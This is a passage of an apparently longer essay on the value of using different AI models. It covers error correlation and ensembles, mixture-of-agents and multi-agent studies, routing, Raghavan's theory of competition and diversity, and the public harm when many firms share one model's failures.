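*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared two ways of training a very small model on tasks with checkable answers. One retrained the model on correct solutions it had found earlier, and the other strongly penalized it for moving away from the starting model. On a mathematics task, the penalty preserved more variety, but the model solved only 21% of problems within eight tries, compared with 82% under retraining. On a planning task, the penalty both preserved more variety and solved more problems, so the right choice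 depends on how good the starting model is and how varied its solutions are.

All these methods reward or restore variety among one model's answers, so two developers who used them could still end up with models that give the same varied set of answers. To make a model different from its competitors, a developer would have to compare its answers with theirs during training, which none of these methods does.

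## How much another similar model adds

The value of a second model depends on what it is used for. A copy of a good model can help clear a backlog of documents to translate just as well as a different model. But a copy that makes the same mistakes adds little when the user wants a second opinion on whether a translation is right.

### Extra labour

Suppose a firm needs to translate 1,000 documents a day, and one copy of a model can translate 100. Ten copies can translate them all, and the tenth is worth as much as the second because each works on different documents. If each copy translates 80% of its documents correctly, the firm can expect 800 correct translations a day, whether or not the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

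Another copy of a model adds nothing when something else limits the firm's output. If a firm has 1,000 documents to translate each day and each copy can translate 100, an eleventh copy would have nothing to translate. If the firm's editors can check only 600 translations a day, even a seventh copy adds nothing, because the firm can't use unchecked translations. And if the firm has only enough chips to run four copies, it can't get more than 400 translations a day.

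A separately built model that is nearly identical to an existing one also needs chips to run. If a firm can already run as many copies of the existing model as its chips allow, the new model adds no labour unless it is cheaper to run or its developer has spare capacity that the first developer lacks.

### What a second opinion catches

A second opinion can correct the first only where the first is wrong. Suppose a hospital has two models that each give a yes-or-no reading of 100 scans, and each is right on 80. If their errors are independent, the second model is right on 16 of the 20 scans the first gets wrong, and the disagreement alerts the staff. If the models behave identically on a random 60% of scans and independently on the rest, the second is right on only about 6 of those 20, and if it is an exact copy that always gives the same reading, it is right on none of them.

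False alarms, where the second model is wrong and the first is right, fall in the same proportion, so the staff have fewer disagreements to look into. But they miss most of the first model's mistakes.

### Why ten models can count as fewer than two

When models give numbers, such as forecasts or estimates, a user can average them. Suppose each of n models has an error that averages zero and has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error then combines n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

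variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding models shrinks the second term but leaves ρσ², the part of the error they share. The average of n independent models would have variance σ²/n. The effective number of models is therefore the number of independent ones that would give the same variance:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For any positive ρ, this can never exceed 1/ρ.

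| Models averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.67 | 1.36 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.57 | 2.17 | 1.56 | 1.22 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.6, ten models count as about 1.6 independent ones. The second model adds 0.25 to the effective number, and the next eight together add only about 0.3. Averaging all ten reduces the typical error by 20%, compared with 68% if they were independent.

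The 15 small models whose numerical estimates had error correlations of 0.65 to 0.83 would count as only 1.2 to 1.5 independent models. The 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found among wrong answers is a different quantity, so it can't be used as ρ in the formula. The formula also assumes that errors average zero, so it leaves out any bias the models share, such as a 10% overestimate, which averaging would not remove.

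### Three models voting

When models choose among options, a user can take the majority answer. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time on questions with two options. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

If the models are identical, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as one model alone. If they behave identically on 60% of questions and independently on the rest, the result is

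0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 89.6% = 83.8%

Similarity therefore reduces the gain from voting from 9.6 points to 3.8. Even an unlimited number of such models would reach only 88% accuracy, because they would all give the same answer on 60% of the questions.

In this example, the correlation between two models' errors is also 0.6, but a correlation alone doesn't determine how well a vote will do. Suppose all three models are right on 70 of every 100 questions and exactly two are wrong on the other 30, with each pair wrong equally often. Each model is still right 80% of the time, and the correlation is only 0.375. But the vote is wrong on all 30 of those questions, so it does worse than any one model. On questions with more than two options, the two wrong models might choose different answers, which would produce a tie instead of a wrong majority.

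### When diversity costs accuracy

The calculations so far assume equally accurate models. In practice, a user who wants a different model may have to accept a worse one. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an equation that separates the two effects. Let f be the true value, Vᵢ the prediction of model i, and V the average prediction, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1. Each model's error is

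Vᵢ − f = (Vᵢ − V) + (V − f)

Squaring both sides and taking the weighted average removes the cross term, because the deviations from V average zero. Rearranging gives

(V − f)² = Σwᵢ(Vᵢ − f)² − Σwᵢ(Vᵢ − V)²

The squared error of the models' average prediction equals the average of their squared errors minus their disagreement, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. A user can measure the ambiguity without knowing the right answer.

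Suppose the true value is 100 and two models predict 104 and 94. Their squared errors are 16 and 36, which average 26. Both predictions are 5 away from their mean of 99, so the ambiguity is 25 and the squared error of the mean is 1. If the second model instead predicts 80, the ambiguity rises to 144, but the average squared error rises to 208. The mean prediction is then 92, and its squared error is 64, four times that of the first model alone.

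So an average can't be worse than its members are on average, but it can be worse than the best of them. For two models whose errors average zero, a plain average beats the better model alone only if

s² + 2ρs < 3

where s is the typical error of the weaker model divided by that of the stronger. With independent errors, the weaker model's typical error can be up to 73% larger. With a correlation of 0.6 the limit is 23%, and with a correlation of 0.9 it is 5%. A user can give the weaker model less weight, but Krogh and Vedelsby point out that a model can be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the others, that its best weight is zero.

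The researchers also tried to create diversity by training five small networks on partly different data. They used 200 examples of a simple function but withheld a different 40 from each network. The combined error was about the same as when every network saw all 200. In other versions of the experiment, withholding data sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, so making the models more different in this way did not reliably reduce the error.

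### The claim that diversity beats ability

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, made a bolder claim. Under certain conditions, they argued, a team picked at random will beat a team made up of the best individuals. Their theorem concerns problem solvers who search for the best of many solutions, and it makes four assumptions:

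- A solver never makes a solution worse.
- No solver always finds the best solution.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver can improve it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

The theorem compares a team drawn at random from a population of solvers with a team of the same size made up of the best solvers from a much larger random draw. With probability one, there are sizes for the teams and the larger draw at which the random team does better. The proof relies on repeated draws of the same solver. A large enough random team almost certainly includes someone who can improve any solution short of the best. But if the larger draw is big enough, copies of the best solver fill the other team, which then gets stuck wherever that solver does.

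Hong and Page also simulated teams searching for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12, and moved ahead by one of them whenever that led to a higher value. Team members took turns, each starting where the last had stopped, until no member could improve the result. Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best solvers averaged 92.56 and teams of ten random solvers averaged 94.53. Choosing random solvers sacrificed little individual ability here because the solvers were nearly equal. In one run they report, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3.

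Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails if two solutions can have the same value, because a solver may then move to a different solution without improving on the old one. Thompson illustrates the corrected proof with six solvers. Fifty random picks from the six will almost certainly include all of them, while the best fifty out of 10,000 picks will almost certainly be fifty copies of the best solver. The first team unsurprisingly wins, because it has the best solver plus five others, while the second is equivalent to the best solver working alone. Thompson adds that this has no bearing on hiring, since employers can't hire copies of the same applicant.

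The objection about cloning is weaker for AI models, because users can run fifty copies of the best one. But Thompson also objects that the theorem assumes copies add nothing, which rules out dividing the work. Ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would all paint the same wall, whereas ten people would probably divide up the walls. The theorem is therefore about second opinions and doesn't address the value of copies as labour.

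Thompson also reran the simulation with teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These teams did worse than the median random team, so Thompson credits Hong and Page's result to randomness rather than diversity. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues reply that the problem was Hong and Page's measure. It compares the order of the step lengths as well as the lengths, so a team can score highly while trying few different steps. When Grim and colleagues built teams that covered as many step lengths as possible, those teams clearly beat random ones. They also note that an extra condition about ties repairs the theorem.

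Hong and Page's own simulations also limit the claim that diversity beats ability. Each problem is a circle of random values, and a solver that does well on one is no more likely to do well on the next, so the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring values more alike, skill carried over from one problem to another, and teams of the best solvers narrowly beat randomly chosen teams. Random teams won again when solvers could choose from a wider range of step lengths. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that they give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

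Language models probably resemble the solvers with transferable skill more than the lucky ones, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. That is some reason to favour the best model, but the simulations aren't enough to answer the question for real models.

### Repeating the best model or mixing several

Language models differ from Hong and Page's solvers in that two runs of the same model can give different answers. Repeated runs average out errors that vary by chance, but not errors that come from the weights. Let ρₛ be the error correlation between two runs of the same model, and ρ_d the correlation between runs of different models. For m equally accurate models with k runs each,

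variance of the average = σ²[ρ_d + (ρₛ − ρ_d)/m + (1 − ρₛ)/(mk)]

The first term is the error common to all the models, the second is specific to each model, and the third varies from run to run. The next table uses illustrative correlations of 0.8 within a model and 0.6 between models.

| Use of six calls | Variance, as a share of σ² | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| One model, six times | 0.83 | 1.20 |
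| Two models, three times each | 0.73 | 1.36 |
| Six models, once each | 0.67 | 1.50 |

When the models are equally accurate, mixing them works better than running one model repeatedly, and even unlimited runs of one model would reach an effective number of only 1.25. But if the six models each had a mean squared error 25% larger than that of the best model, mixing them would do only as well as six runs of the best model.

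Early experiments seemed to favour mixing different models. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a method in which several models answer a request and a model then combines their answers. Using only open models, the method scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni. However, the method used many answers to each request, while GPT-4 Omni gave only one.

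*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison fairer by repeating the best model. It used six open models from the earlier work and the same combining model throughout. The score is how often a GPT-4-based judge preferred the result to a reference answer, adjusted for length.

| Answers used | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One from the weakest model | 25.4% |
| One from the strongest model | 53.1% |
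| Mixed answers from six models | 59.1% |
| Six from the strongest model | 65.7% |

Mixing answers from the six models worked better than using a single answer but worse than using repeated answers from the strongest model. The six models averaged only 37% on their own, so mixing them added variety but lowered quality a lot. Wang and colleagues had also tried using a single model for all the answers and got a different result. Li and colleagues suspect that Wang's group repeated a weaker model.

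In another experiment, Li and colleagues used three small models, one general, one for coding and one for mathematics. They tried 13 mixtures of six answers and compared them with six answers from the strongest model for each test. The general model combined the answers in every case.

| Answers used | General knowledge | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from the test's strongest model | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
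| Best mixture for that test | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six from the test's strongest model | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |

On code and mathematics, even the best mixture did worse than a single answer from the specialist. In mathematics, combining six answers from the specialist also did worse than using one, presumably because the general model that combined them was much weaker at mathematics and made some good answers worse.

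Across about 70 mixtures and settings, the models' average accuracy and their variety both predicted better results. An increase of one standard deviation in average accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, depending on the test, and the same increase in variety with a gain of 1.4 to 2.8 points. So variety helps, but in these mixtures it usually didn't make up for the accuracy lost to get it.

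Mixing does better when the models are about equally good. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B both scored about 66% on general knowledge. Combining three answers from each gave 70.7%, compared with 69.0% for six from Qwen and 71.3% for six from Llama. A user who didn't know which model to repeat would have done slightly better on average with the mixture than by picking one at random.

Adding a different model can still help after many answers from one model have been combined. Li and colleagues combined 30 answers from Qwen, then added answers from another model. Adding Llama raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding a coding model 5% weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5%. This fits the formula, because 30 runs remove nearly all the error that varies from run to run, and only a different model can reduce the rest. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and most are small, so the exact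 trade-off may differ for current ones.

### Who picks the answer

*When Agents Disagree (2026)* offers an explanation for the conflict between the two mixture studies. In its experiments, a diverse team did much better than a uniform one when a judge selected the best answer, but had no advantage under majority voting. Selection also did much better than having a model combine the answers into a new one.

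For example, suppose two identical models are each right 80% of the time, and a third is right 60% of the time with independent errors. In a vote, the identical pair always wins, so the third model changes nothing. But a perfect judge would pick a right answer whenever any model gave one, so adding the third model raises the judge's accuracy from 80% to 92%, even though it lowers the team's average accuracy.

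A good judge is easiest to find when answers are much easier to check than to produce, as with code that a program can test. An essay or a forecast may have no reliable check, and a judge that is a similar model may prefer the same wrong answer. A user without a good judge has more reason to run the strongest model repeatedly.

### Mixed teams with the same number of calls

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), Yang, Qu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about mixing. They compared teams of 2 to 16 agents (model instances with their own instructions) on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. The agents used Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some teams also gave each agent a different persona, such as "a careful logician". The table shows the results when the agents voted.

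| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | 16 | 65.5% |
| Same model, different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models, same prompt | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% |

In the headline result, 2 agents with different personas and different models matched 16 identical ones. When only the models differed, it took 4 agents to match them.

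The baseline is also weaker than the one Li and colleagues used, because it averages the accuracy of same-model teams across the three models instead of using the best model's accuracy. If the same-model teams scored 75%, 65% and 56%, their average would be about 65%, and a mixed team scoring 71.5% would beat that average but lose to the best model's team. The results therefore show that mixing beats choosing one of the three models at random. A user who knows which model is best would need to compare the mixed team with a team of that model.

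Yang and colleagues also estimated the effective number of different lines of reasoning in each team from the embeddings of its answers. On ARC, a science test, this number and the accuracy of the team's vote did not always rise together.

| Team | Effective number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| Same model, different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models, same prompt | 1.25 | 83.8% |
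| Different models and personas | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Measured by embeddings, personas made the answers more varied than different models did, but they added only 0.2 points of accuracy, compared with 2.5 for different models. Embeddings reflect differences in content and phrasing whether or not those differences correct errors. A user who chose a team by this measure would have picked personas and got the less accurate team.

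Agents can also discuss their answers instead of just voting, which makes costs harder to compare. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many separate answers would use as many tokens as a debate. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' latest answers, the number is

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the share of tokens in a single call that the model writes itself. If r is one half, a two-round debate among five agents costs as much as 20 separate answers.

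Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies of agents that work together. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where the team beat a single answer, it did no better than repeated answers from one agent. In data from one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a vote among five answers was right 74.7% of the time. When the five agents debated, accuracy was 71.5%, even though the debate used more computation than the vote. The audit examined the value of communication rather than of mixing models, but it shows that a mixed team's gain over one answer may come entirely from the extra answers.

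Debate can make a team less accurate. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer has a 30% chance of correcting it, and an agent with a right answer has a 10% chance of abandoning it. If 80% of agents start right, then 6% of all agents switch from wrong to right and 8% switch from right to wrong, so accuracy falls to 78%. With these probabilities, a round of debate helps only if fewer than 75% of agents start right.

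Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that when all agents have the same evidence, communication can't add information about the answer, although it may help them use their evidence better. This applies to copies of one model with the same prompt. Different models may have learned different things in training, so communication between them can add information, but less if they trained on much the same text.

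### Giving each model the work it does best

A user can also benefit from a different model through routing, which means sending each task to the model most likely to do it well. The two invented models described earlier were each right on 78% of 500 questions, but one was better at programming and the other at reading images. Sending each of those tasks to the better model would raise the total from 390 right answers to 420, or 84%, and each question would still need only one call. Asking both models every question would give 468 right answers if the user could always recognise a right one, but it would cost twice as much, plus the cost of checking.

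In Li and colleagues' experiment with three small models, the coding model was the best single choice on an equal mix of the three tests. Combining six of its answers scored 59.7%. The best mixture of models scored 60.0%, a gain of only 0.35 points. Routing each test to its strongest model scored 62.7%, a gain of 3 points. This was an ideal case for routing because the researchers told the system which test each question came from, while a real router would sometimes choose the wrong model.

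*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments (2026)* tested mixed pairs, in which one model plans a task and another carries it out. It compared each pair with two teams that split the same budget, each using a single model for both roles. If one team solves 40% of tasks at $1 each and the other solves 60% at $3, splitting the tasks equally between them solves 50% at an average of $2. A mixed pair that costs $2 per task therefore has to solve more than 50% to show a gain.

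On SWEBench, a test of fixing real software problems, GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 scored 44 points higher than the split budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1 scored 36 points lower. These extreme cases exaggerate what a typical pair would gain or lose, but they show that different models don't always make a good team. On FinanceBench, where the four commercially hosted models had similar accuracy, mixing them made almost no difference. A second opinion is more useful when the models are similarly accurate, but dividing roles between models helps only if their skills or prices differ.

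A mixed team can also save money without being more accurate. *Dr. MAS (2026)* used three agents for search tasks: one to search, one to answer and one to check the work. Using 3-billion-parameter models instead of 7-billion-parameter ones to search and answer cut the cost by 41.8% and the waiting time by 31.6%, and left performance nearly unchanged. The savings came from using cheaper models for the easier roles, so they don't require the models to make different mistakes.

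### Choosing a second model

*Which Models Work Well Together? (2026)* notes that people who build teams of models still rely largely on rules of thumb, such as mixing model families. Having different developers is weak evidence that two models make different errors, as the near-copies from Google and Writer showed. A better test is to run the current model several times on questions with known answers, find those it still gets wrong, and count how many of them each candidate gets right.

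Suppose the current model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and 200 wrong. The two candidates have these results:

| Candidate | Right overall | Right where the current model is wrong | Wrong where the current model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 820 | 30 | 10 |
| D | 750 | 80 | 130 |

C would be the better replacement for the current model. As a second opinion, D could correct more of the current model's mistakes than C could, but it would also contradict 130 right answers. Let x be the chance that the user picks the right answer when exactly one of the two models is right. The user would get 790 + 40x right answers with C and 670 + 210x with D. D improves on the current model alone only if x is above 62%, and on C only if x is above 71%. A programmer who can run tests on both answers may well do better with D, while someone who has to guess which answer is right would do better with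 C.

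## Why competing users gain from using different models

When users compete, the value of a model also depends on which models their rivals use. If two advertising agencies pitching to the same client ask the same model for a slogan, a good slogan may be worth little to either because the other has a similar one.

### Similar tools and similar work

People who use the same AI tools tend to produce more similar work. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment in which some writers had access to story ideas from a language model. Across 293 stories, 600 evaluators found those written with these ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative. But these stories were also more like each other. The University of Exeter's press release, *AI found to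 boost individual creativity*, explains that writers who learn that AI improves their ratings have a reason to use it more, which could make stories even more alike.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, scored more than 880,000 texts for the complexity of their writing and measured how much the scores varied. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance fell among Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. The amount of AI-written text predicted later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news. The timing alone can't establish a cause, and variance among the abstracts was already falling before the release.

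A second test gives better evidence of causation. The researchers took 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT and had three models polish them. This reportedly reduced the variance by 21% to 50%, although variance rose when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts. The meaning of the texts hardly changed, so the test measures similarity of style, not ideas. It also used old models, such as GPT-3.5.

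### A game that penalises common answers

Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, argues that competition encourages diversity, because people who sell their work have a reason to make it different. His example is the word game Scattergories, in which players get a letter and a category, such as S and "fish", and score only if their answer is valid and nobody else gives it. "Salmon" is the obvious answer, so "snapper" may be a better one. A player who sees a rival secretly using ChatGPT might do better with a different chatbot.

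In Raghavan's mathematical version, each of n users makes one piece of content with an AI model. There are many types of content, and type k is worth d to a user who is the only one to make it. If C users make it, each of them earns

d / C^γ

where γ sets the penalty for overlap. If γ is 0, overlap costs nothing. If γ is 1, the users share the value equally, and if γ is infinite, only unique content earns anything, as in Scattergories.

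Users can change how often a model produces each type by changing the prompt or the settings, but Raghavan assumes that they can't change the order of the types from most to least likely. If a model is more likely to compare time to a river than to a thief, a prompt can make the two equally likely but can't make the thief more likely. Without some limit like this, users who share a model could all get completely different work from it. He also assumes that users can get any set of probabilities that keeps the order.

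### Two users and two types of content

Raghavan gives an example with two users and two types of content, worth 3 and 2. Users who make the same type share its value equally. A user without competition would always make the first type. If both users did this, they would earn 1.5 each, and either could earn more by sometimes making the second type.

Let p be the probability that a user makes the first type. If the rival uses the same probability, the expected earnings from each type are

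first type: 3(1 − p) + 1.5p = 3 − 1.5p

second type: 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

In equilibrium, neither user can gain by changing strategy alone, so both types must earn the same. This gives p = 4/5, and each user expects to earn 1.8.

Consumers would be better off with more variety. Raghavan measures the benefit to society by the total value of the types that at least one user makes:

3[1 − (1 − p)²] + 2(1 − p²)

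The total is highest when 6(1 − p) = 4p, so p = 3/5. It is then 3.8, compared with 3.6 in equilibrium and 3 if both users always make the first type. In equilibrium, the users make the first type too often because a second copy adds nothing to the total but still earns its maker 1.5, which comes out of the rival's share.

Applying Raghavan's formulas to other cases gives these results:

| Case | First type's share in equilibrium | Share that is best for society |
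|---|---|---|
| Two users, value shared equally | 80% | 60% |
| Three users, value shared equally | 68% | 55% |
| Very many users, value shared equally | 60% | 50% |
| Two users, only unique content earns | 60% | 60% |

The table illustrates three theorems that Raghavan proves for users who share one model and follow the same strategy. Adding a competitor or strengthening the penalty for overlap never makes the equilibrium less diverse. The equilibrium is never more diverse than the best outcome for society, although the two can be the same, as in the last row. Raghavan calls one distribution more diverse than another only if, for every number k, its k most common types have a combined share no larger than that of the other's k most common types.

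He also proves that the best outcome is worth at most twice as much as an equilibrium. The loss can come close to that limit. Suppose ten users can each make either one type worth 1 or any of many other types worth 0.1 each. If all ten make the first type, they split its value and earn 0.1 each, so nobody would earn more by switching. The total value is then 1, but it would be 1.9 if nine of them each made a different minor type.

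### When a weaker model is worth more

Suppose one of the two users can switch to a model that ranks the second type first. This model is worse for a lone user, who could earn 3 with the original model but at most 2.5 with the new one, by making both types equally often. But if each of the two users makes only the type their own model ranks first, they earn 3 and 2, both more than the 1.8 they expected when they shared a model. The user who switches gains only once the rival stops making the second type, because both types earn 1.8 while the rival still mixes them.

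In another of Raghavan's examples, most users choose the weaker model. Suppose model A reliably produces one type of content worth 1, but mostly produces worthless content when asked for anything else. Model B produces two other types, each worth 0.9. A lone user would choose A. With three users, one chooses A and earns 1, while the other two choose B and each pick one of its two types at random. They make the same type half the time, so each earns an average of 0.675. Either would earn 0.5 by joining the first user on A.

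A standard benchmark that tests one answer at a time would rank A first and would not measure the value of B. But being different is not enough to attract users. Raghavan proves that a model that ranks worthless content first can fail to attract anyone, however many users compete. A model that ranks every type correctly by value can keep all the users, because they can vary their work without switching models. Any other model can lose some users to a suitable rival once enough users compete.

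### Experiments with words and icons

Raghavan tested these predictions by having six small open models play Scattergories with 25 pairs of letters and categories. A seventh model judged whether the answers were valid, and players who gave the same valid answer shared the point. Each player could adjust their model's temperature, a setting that, when raised, makes the model choose less likely words more often. For each model and pair, Raghavan collected 2,000 answers at each temperature and used them to simulate games with up to 15 players.

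As more players joined, the equilibrium temperature rose, so answers became more varied. The equilibrium temperature stayed below the one that was best for the group, as the theory predicts, but the resulting loss to the group was well under the theoretical limit. Some games had no equilibrium in which everyone chose the same temperature.

A lone player did best with Llama 3.1, which gave a valid answer 92% of the time at its best temperature, compared with 68% for Phi-3.5. With more players or a stronger penalty for overlap, Phi-3.5 did better. When players could choose between the two models, a clear majority chose Phi-3.5 in the larger games. Llama's first answer was usually valid, but at higher temperatures much of its added variety came from wrong answers, while Phi-3.5 had a wider range of valid answers.

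For every pair of models, both attracted some players once the game was large enough. This was true even of Llama 3.2, a smaller relative of Llama 3.1 that did worse at every level of competition when all players used the same model. Price was not a factor in the experiment. The scoring counted "swordfish" and "sword fish" as different answers, which may have favoured models with less consistent spelling.

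The second experiment used four image models and 30 app icons with written descriptions. Each player's model drew an icon from the description, and the player whose image was closest to the real icon won. Players could choose a model but couldn't change the prompt.

| Image model | Average distance from the real icon |
|---|---|
| CogView4 | 0.413 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.428 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.442 |
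| PixArt-Sigma | 0.462 |

CogView4 was the best model on average, but players also chose other models. As the number of players grew from 2 to 20, they spread across more models and the images became more varied. The choices best for consumers would have produced even more variety but brought the winning images only slightly closer to the real icons.

The results depended on how Raghavan measured the distance between images. With a second measure, FLUX.1-dev was the best model and nobody chose CogView4 in equilibrium. A good model can therefore lose all its users if it offers too little beyond what the leading model provides. Which model loses its users may depend on what consumers notice.

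### Whether prompting can replace switching

Users would have less reason to switch models if they could get distinctive work from any of them by writing better prompts. Raghavan tested this possibility by running each of the six language models with 11 prompts at three temperatures, which gave 198 combinations. Some prompts asked for creative answers that nobody else would think of. For each pair of combinations, he calculated how much probability would have to move to give one set of answers the same ranking as the other. A clustering program that used only these distances sorted all the combinations by model without a mistake. It did so again after he added three prompts designed to produce unusual answers, although one of them changed the rankings somewhat more.

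The choice of model affected the rankings more than the choice of prompt did. But the test excluded any answer that appeared fewer than 10 times among 9,900 responses, and competitors most want rare answers. It also used short prompts, and Raghavan acknowledges that detailed prompts or personal information could make a bigger difference. For example, a novelist who supplies 20 pages of notes may get a plot that nobody else would.

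Users can also edit what a model gives them. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) describes two randomised trials in which some people could use GPT-5 mini and others wrote alone. In the first, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the second, 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera. Half were offered bonuses for originality and half for quality.

Among people who used AI, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied texts, but the difference was statistically significant only in the larger trial. Their texts were still less varied than those of people who wrote without AI, and their technical quality was somewhat lower. This supports the idea that competition encourages variety, but switching models can't explain the result because everyone with AI used the same model. Much of the gain seems to have come from people's own edits, since those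 rewarded for originality kept less of the model's wording. In the story trial, they also spent up to 50% more time on prompts, without a matching gain in variety.

### When conformity pays

Raghavan's theory covers only markets in which similar work loses value. He contrasts these with teachers who use a model to write homework problems. A teacher loses nothing if a colleague sets the same problem, so competition gives neither of them a reason to set different ones, unless the colleague puts the solutions online.

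In some markets, being similar is an advantage. Readers may find standard language clearer, and reviewers may take it as a sign of competence. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which writers decide how far to adopt an AI model's style. These writers may conform more than is best for the group, because they don't take into account the value of their distinctive style to others. The resulting loss has no fixed limit across cases, whereas in Raghavan's theory the loss from too little variety can't exceed half the best possible value. The paper tests its theory only in simulations, so how often real writers conform too much is an open question.

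Having more models to choose from does not guarantee more variety, even when similar work loses value. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) gives an example in which two platforms use different models until they gain access to a third that performs well for all users. Both then switch to it, and the benefit to users falls from 0.85 to 0.84. This limits the broader claim that competition produces variety, but it doesn't contradict Raghavan's theorem, which is about adding users rather than models.

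### How different the other model has to be

Switching also helps less when different models give similar answers, as they often do. Suppose a rival always gives the leading model's favourite answer, which is valid with probability a. A user who does the same shares the value and earns a/2 on average. With another model, the user gives a valid answer with probability b, and a fraction c of those valid answers match the rival's. The user then earns b(1 − c/2), so switching pays if

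b/a > 1/(2 − c)

| Share of valid answers that match the rival's | How accurate the other model must be, relative to the leader |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 95% | 95% |

By this formula, a player whose rival uses Llama 3.1, which is 92% accurate, should switch to Phi-3.5, which is 68% accurate, only if fewer than about 65% of Phi's valid answers match the rival's. In Parikh's one-word census, the most common answer had an average share of 69%. If a less accurate model matched the rival that often, it would have to be at least 76% as accurate as the rival's model to be worth switching to. If it matched 95% of the time, the share that "oak" had among trees, it would have to be nearly as accurate as the rival's model.

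If only unique answers earn anything, a user who copies a rival earns nothing. Any model that sometimes gives a different valid answer is then an improvement, even if it is much less accurate.

The six language models in Raghavan's study date from 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters. Larger and newer models may overlap more, at least in some kinds of answer. The supply of different models also depends on developers. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds in theory that developers who get similar results from the same investments can end up with models that have similar capability profiles. Where the available models are nearly interchangeable, a user who wants to stand out has to rely more on editing and on information that rivals lack.

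## What shared failures cost everyone else

A writer has a reason to avoid the model a rival uses, but many of the losses from similarity are externalities that fall on patients, shoppers and job applicants. Buyers therefore choose uncommon models less often than would be best for everyone.

### Why buyers ignore the shared risk

Suppose ten companies process a country's card payments, and each uses an AI model to detect fraud. On the busiest shopping day of the year, the best model has a 10% chance of a fault that makes it block every payment. If one company stops, most shoppers can use another card, but if all ten stop, shops can hardly sell anything. Let the total harm be the square of the number of companies that stop, so the harm is 1 unit if one stops, 4 if two stop and 100 if all ten stop. Each company that stops bears 1 unit of the harm, and the public bears the rest.

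| Models in use | Expected loss per company | Expected total harm |
|---|---|---|
| All ten share the best model | 0.10 | 10.0 |
| Nine share it, and one uses a separate model that fails 12% of the time | 0.10 for the nine, 0.12 for the other | 8.4 |
| Ten separate models, each failing 12% of the time | 0.12 | 2.5 |

The expected harm in the first row is 10% of 100, or 10. The models in the last row fail independently, so the expected square of the number of failures is the variance of that number plus the square of its mean, which is 10 × 0.12 × 0.88 + 1.2², or about 2.5.

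Leaving the shared model would raise a company's own expected loss by 0.02 and lower the total harm by about 1.6. Nearly all the benefit would go to others, so the company stays. A fee of slightly more than 0.02 for using the shared model would make the first company leave.

The result depends on harm growing faster than the number of failures. If harm were proportional to that number, the shared model would be better, with an expected harm of 1.0 compared with 1.2 for ten separate models. Sharing is also safer when a single failure does all the damage. If ten laboratories each rely on a model to keep the same dangerous recipe secret, and each model fails 10% of the time, at least one of ten independent models will fail 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), compared with 10% for a shared model.

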